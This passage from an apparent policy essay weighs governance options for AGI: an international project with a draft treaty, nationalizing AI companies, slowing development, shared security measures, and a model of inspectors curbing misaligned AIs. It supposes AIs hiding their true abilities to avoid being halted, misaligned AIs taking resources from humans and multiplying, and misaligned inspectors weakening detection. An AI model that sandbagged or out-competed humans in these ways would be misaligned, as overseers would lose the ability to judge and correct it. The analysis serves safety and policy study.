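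A central project could also be international. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI quickly improved itself. Its builders might be able to disarm every other country and prevent anyone from catching up, which would make them a world government in practice. This is a reason for several democratic governments to run the project together, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The members would have fixed voting weights, so no country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Their agreement would expire after some years, and countries outside it would receive large benefits and credible promises of independence. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project.

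These features would lower the risk of tyranny without removing it. An agreement that expires after ten years is useful only if the project can't refuse to let it expire. The note presents the features as desirable if the project becomes a world government, but leaves open whether they would be best overall.

Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that governments should take over AI companies because oligarchs can't be trusted with such a dangerous technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, according to Fortune (2026). In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, partly because they could use their products to manipulate millions of users. Nationalization would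 take this power from the companies but could give it to whoever controlled the government.

Slowing AI development could also change who holds power. In a 2026 *Al Bayan* column, Adam Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for pacing the technology, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules to protect their own fragile monopoly. They may still have been right about the danger. But there would be fewer AI powers under a rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow than under one that slowed the leaders and let others catch up.

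### Measures that suit either belief

Work on making AIs care about people helps in both kinds of world. Suppose this work raises a in the model from 0.4 to 0.5 and h from 0.3 to 0.4. The central project's value rises to 0.50. The multipolar world's value rises from 0.15 to 0.20 if w is 0, and from 0.43 to 0.44 if w is 0.8. The gain is small in the last case because someone who values the AIs' society so highly thinks little is lost when it leaves humans out.

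Better security against theft and checks for secret loyalties, both of which Forethought recommends, are also useful whether there is one project or many. Forethought describes a compromise in which one closely watched project trains the most powerful base models and must share them with private companies, which adapt them and compete for customers. This could reduce racing without giving one organization control over every use of AI, as long as the central project could not keep its best work for itself.

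Mohseni adds measures for people to take while AIs still need human help. People should track how much AIs depend on humans for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable the AIs are. They should make AIs' promises binding while humans can still halt development, since later promises would reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. They should also avoid a rule that halts any AI above a certain level of ability, because even an aligned AI might then hide what it could do.

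Inspectors need enough power to make misaligned AIs lose more than they gain. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones leave nothing and use the extra to multiply. If inspectors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30% of what those AIs have, misaligned AIs lose 15% on average, which is more than the 10% they gain, so they die out. But if the inspectors come from the same AI population, some of them will be misaligned too, and detection will get worse as misalignment spreads. On these figures, once more than a third of the population is misaligned, misalignment will spread to the rest. So people should choose inspectors from outside the population they inspect, whether there is one AI power or many.

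Other measures make sense only if a particular belief is true. Cutting back on alignment research because AIs will civilize each other makes sense only if c and w are both high, or h is far above 0.3. Helping weaker developers catch up, or releasing the most powerful models for anyone to copy, requires that AIs can contain dangerous rivals and that many powers won't soon become one. Forcing every developer into a single project requires confidence that it will solve alignment and that nobody will capture it. Giving AIs broad legal rights could make rebellion less attractive, but it could also speed up the loss of human bargaining power. These steps would be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, or easily break up a project that has outgrown every rival.
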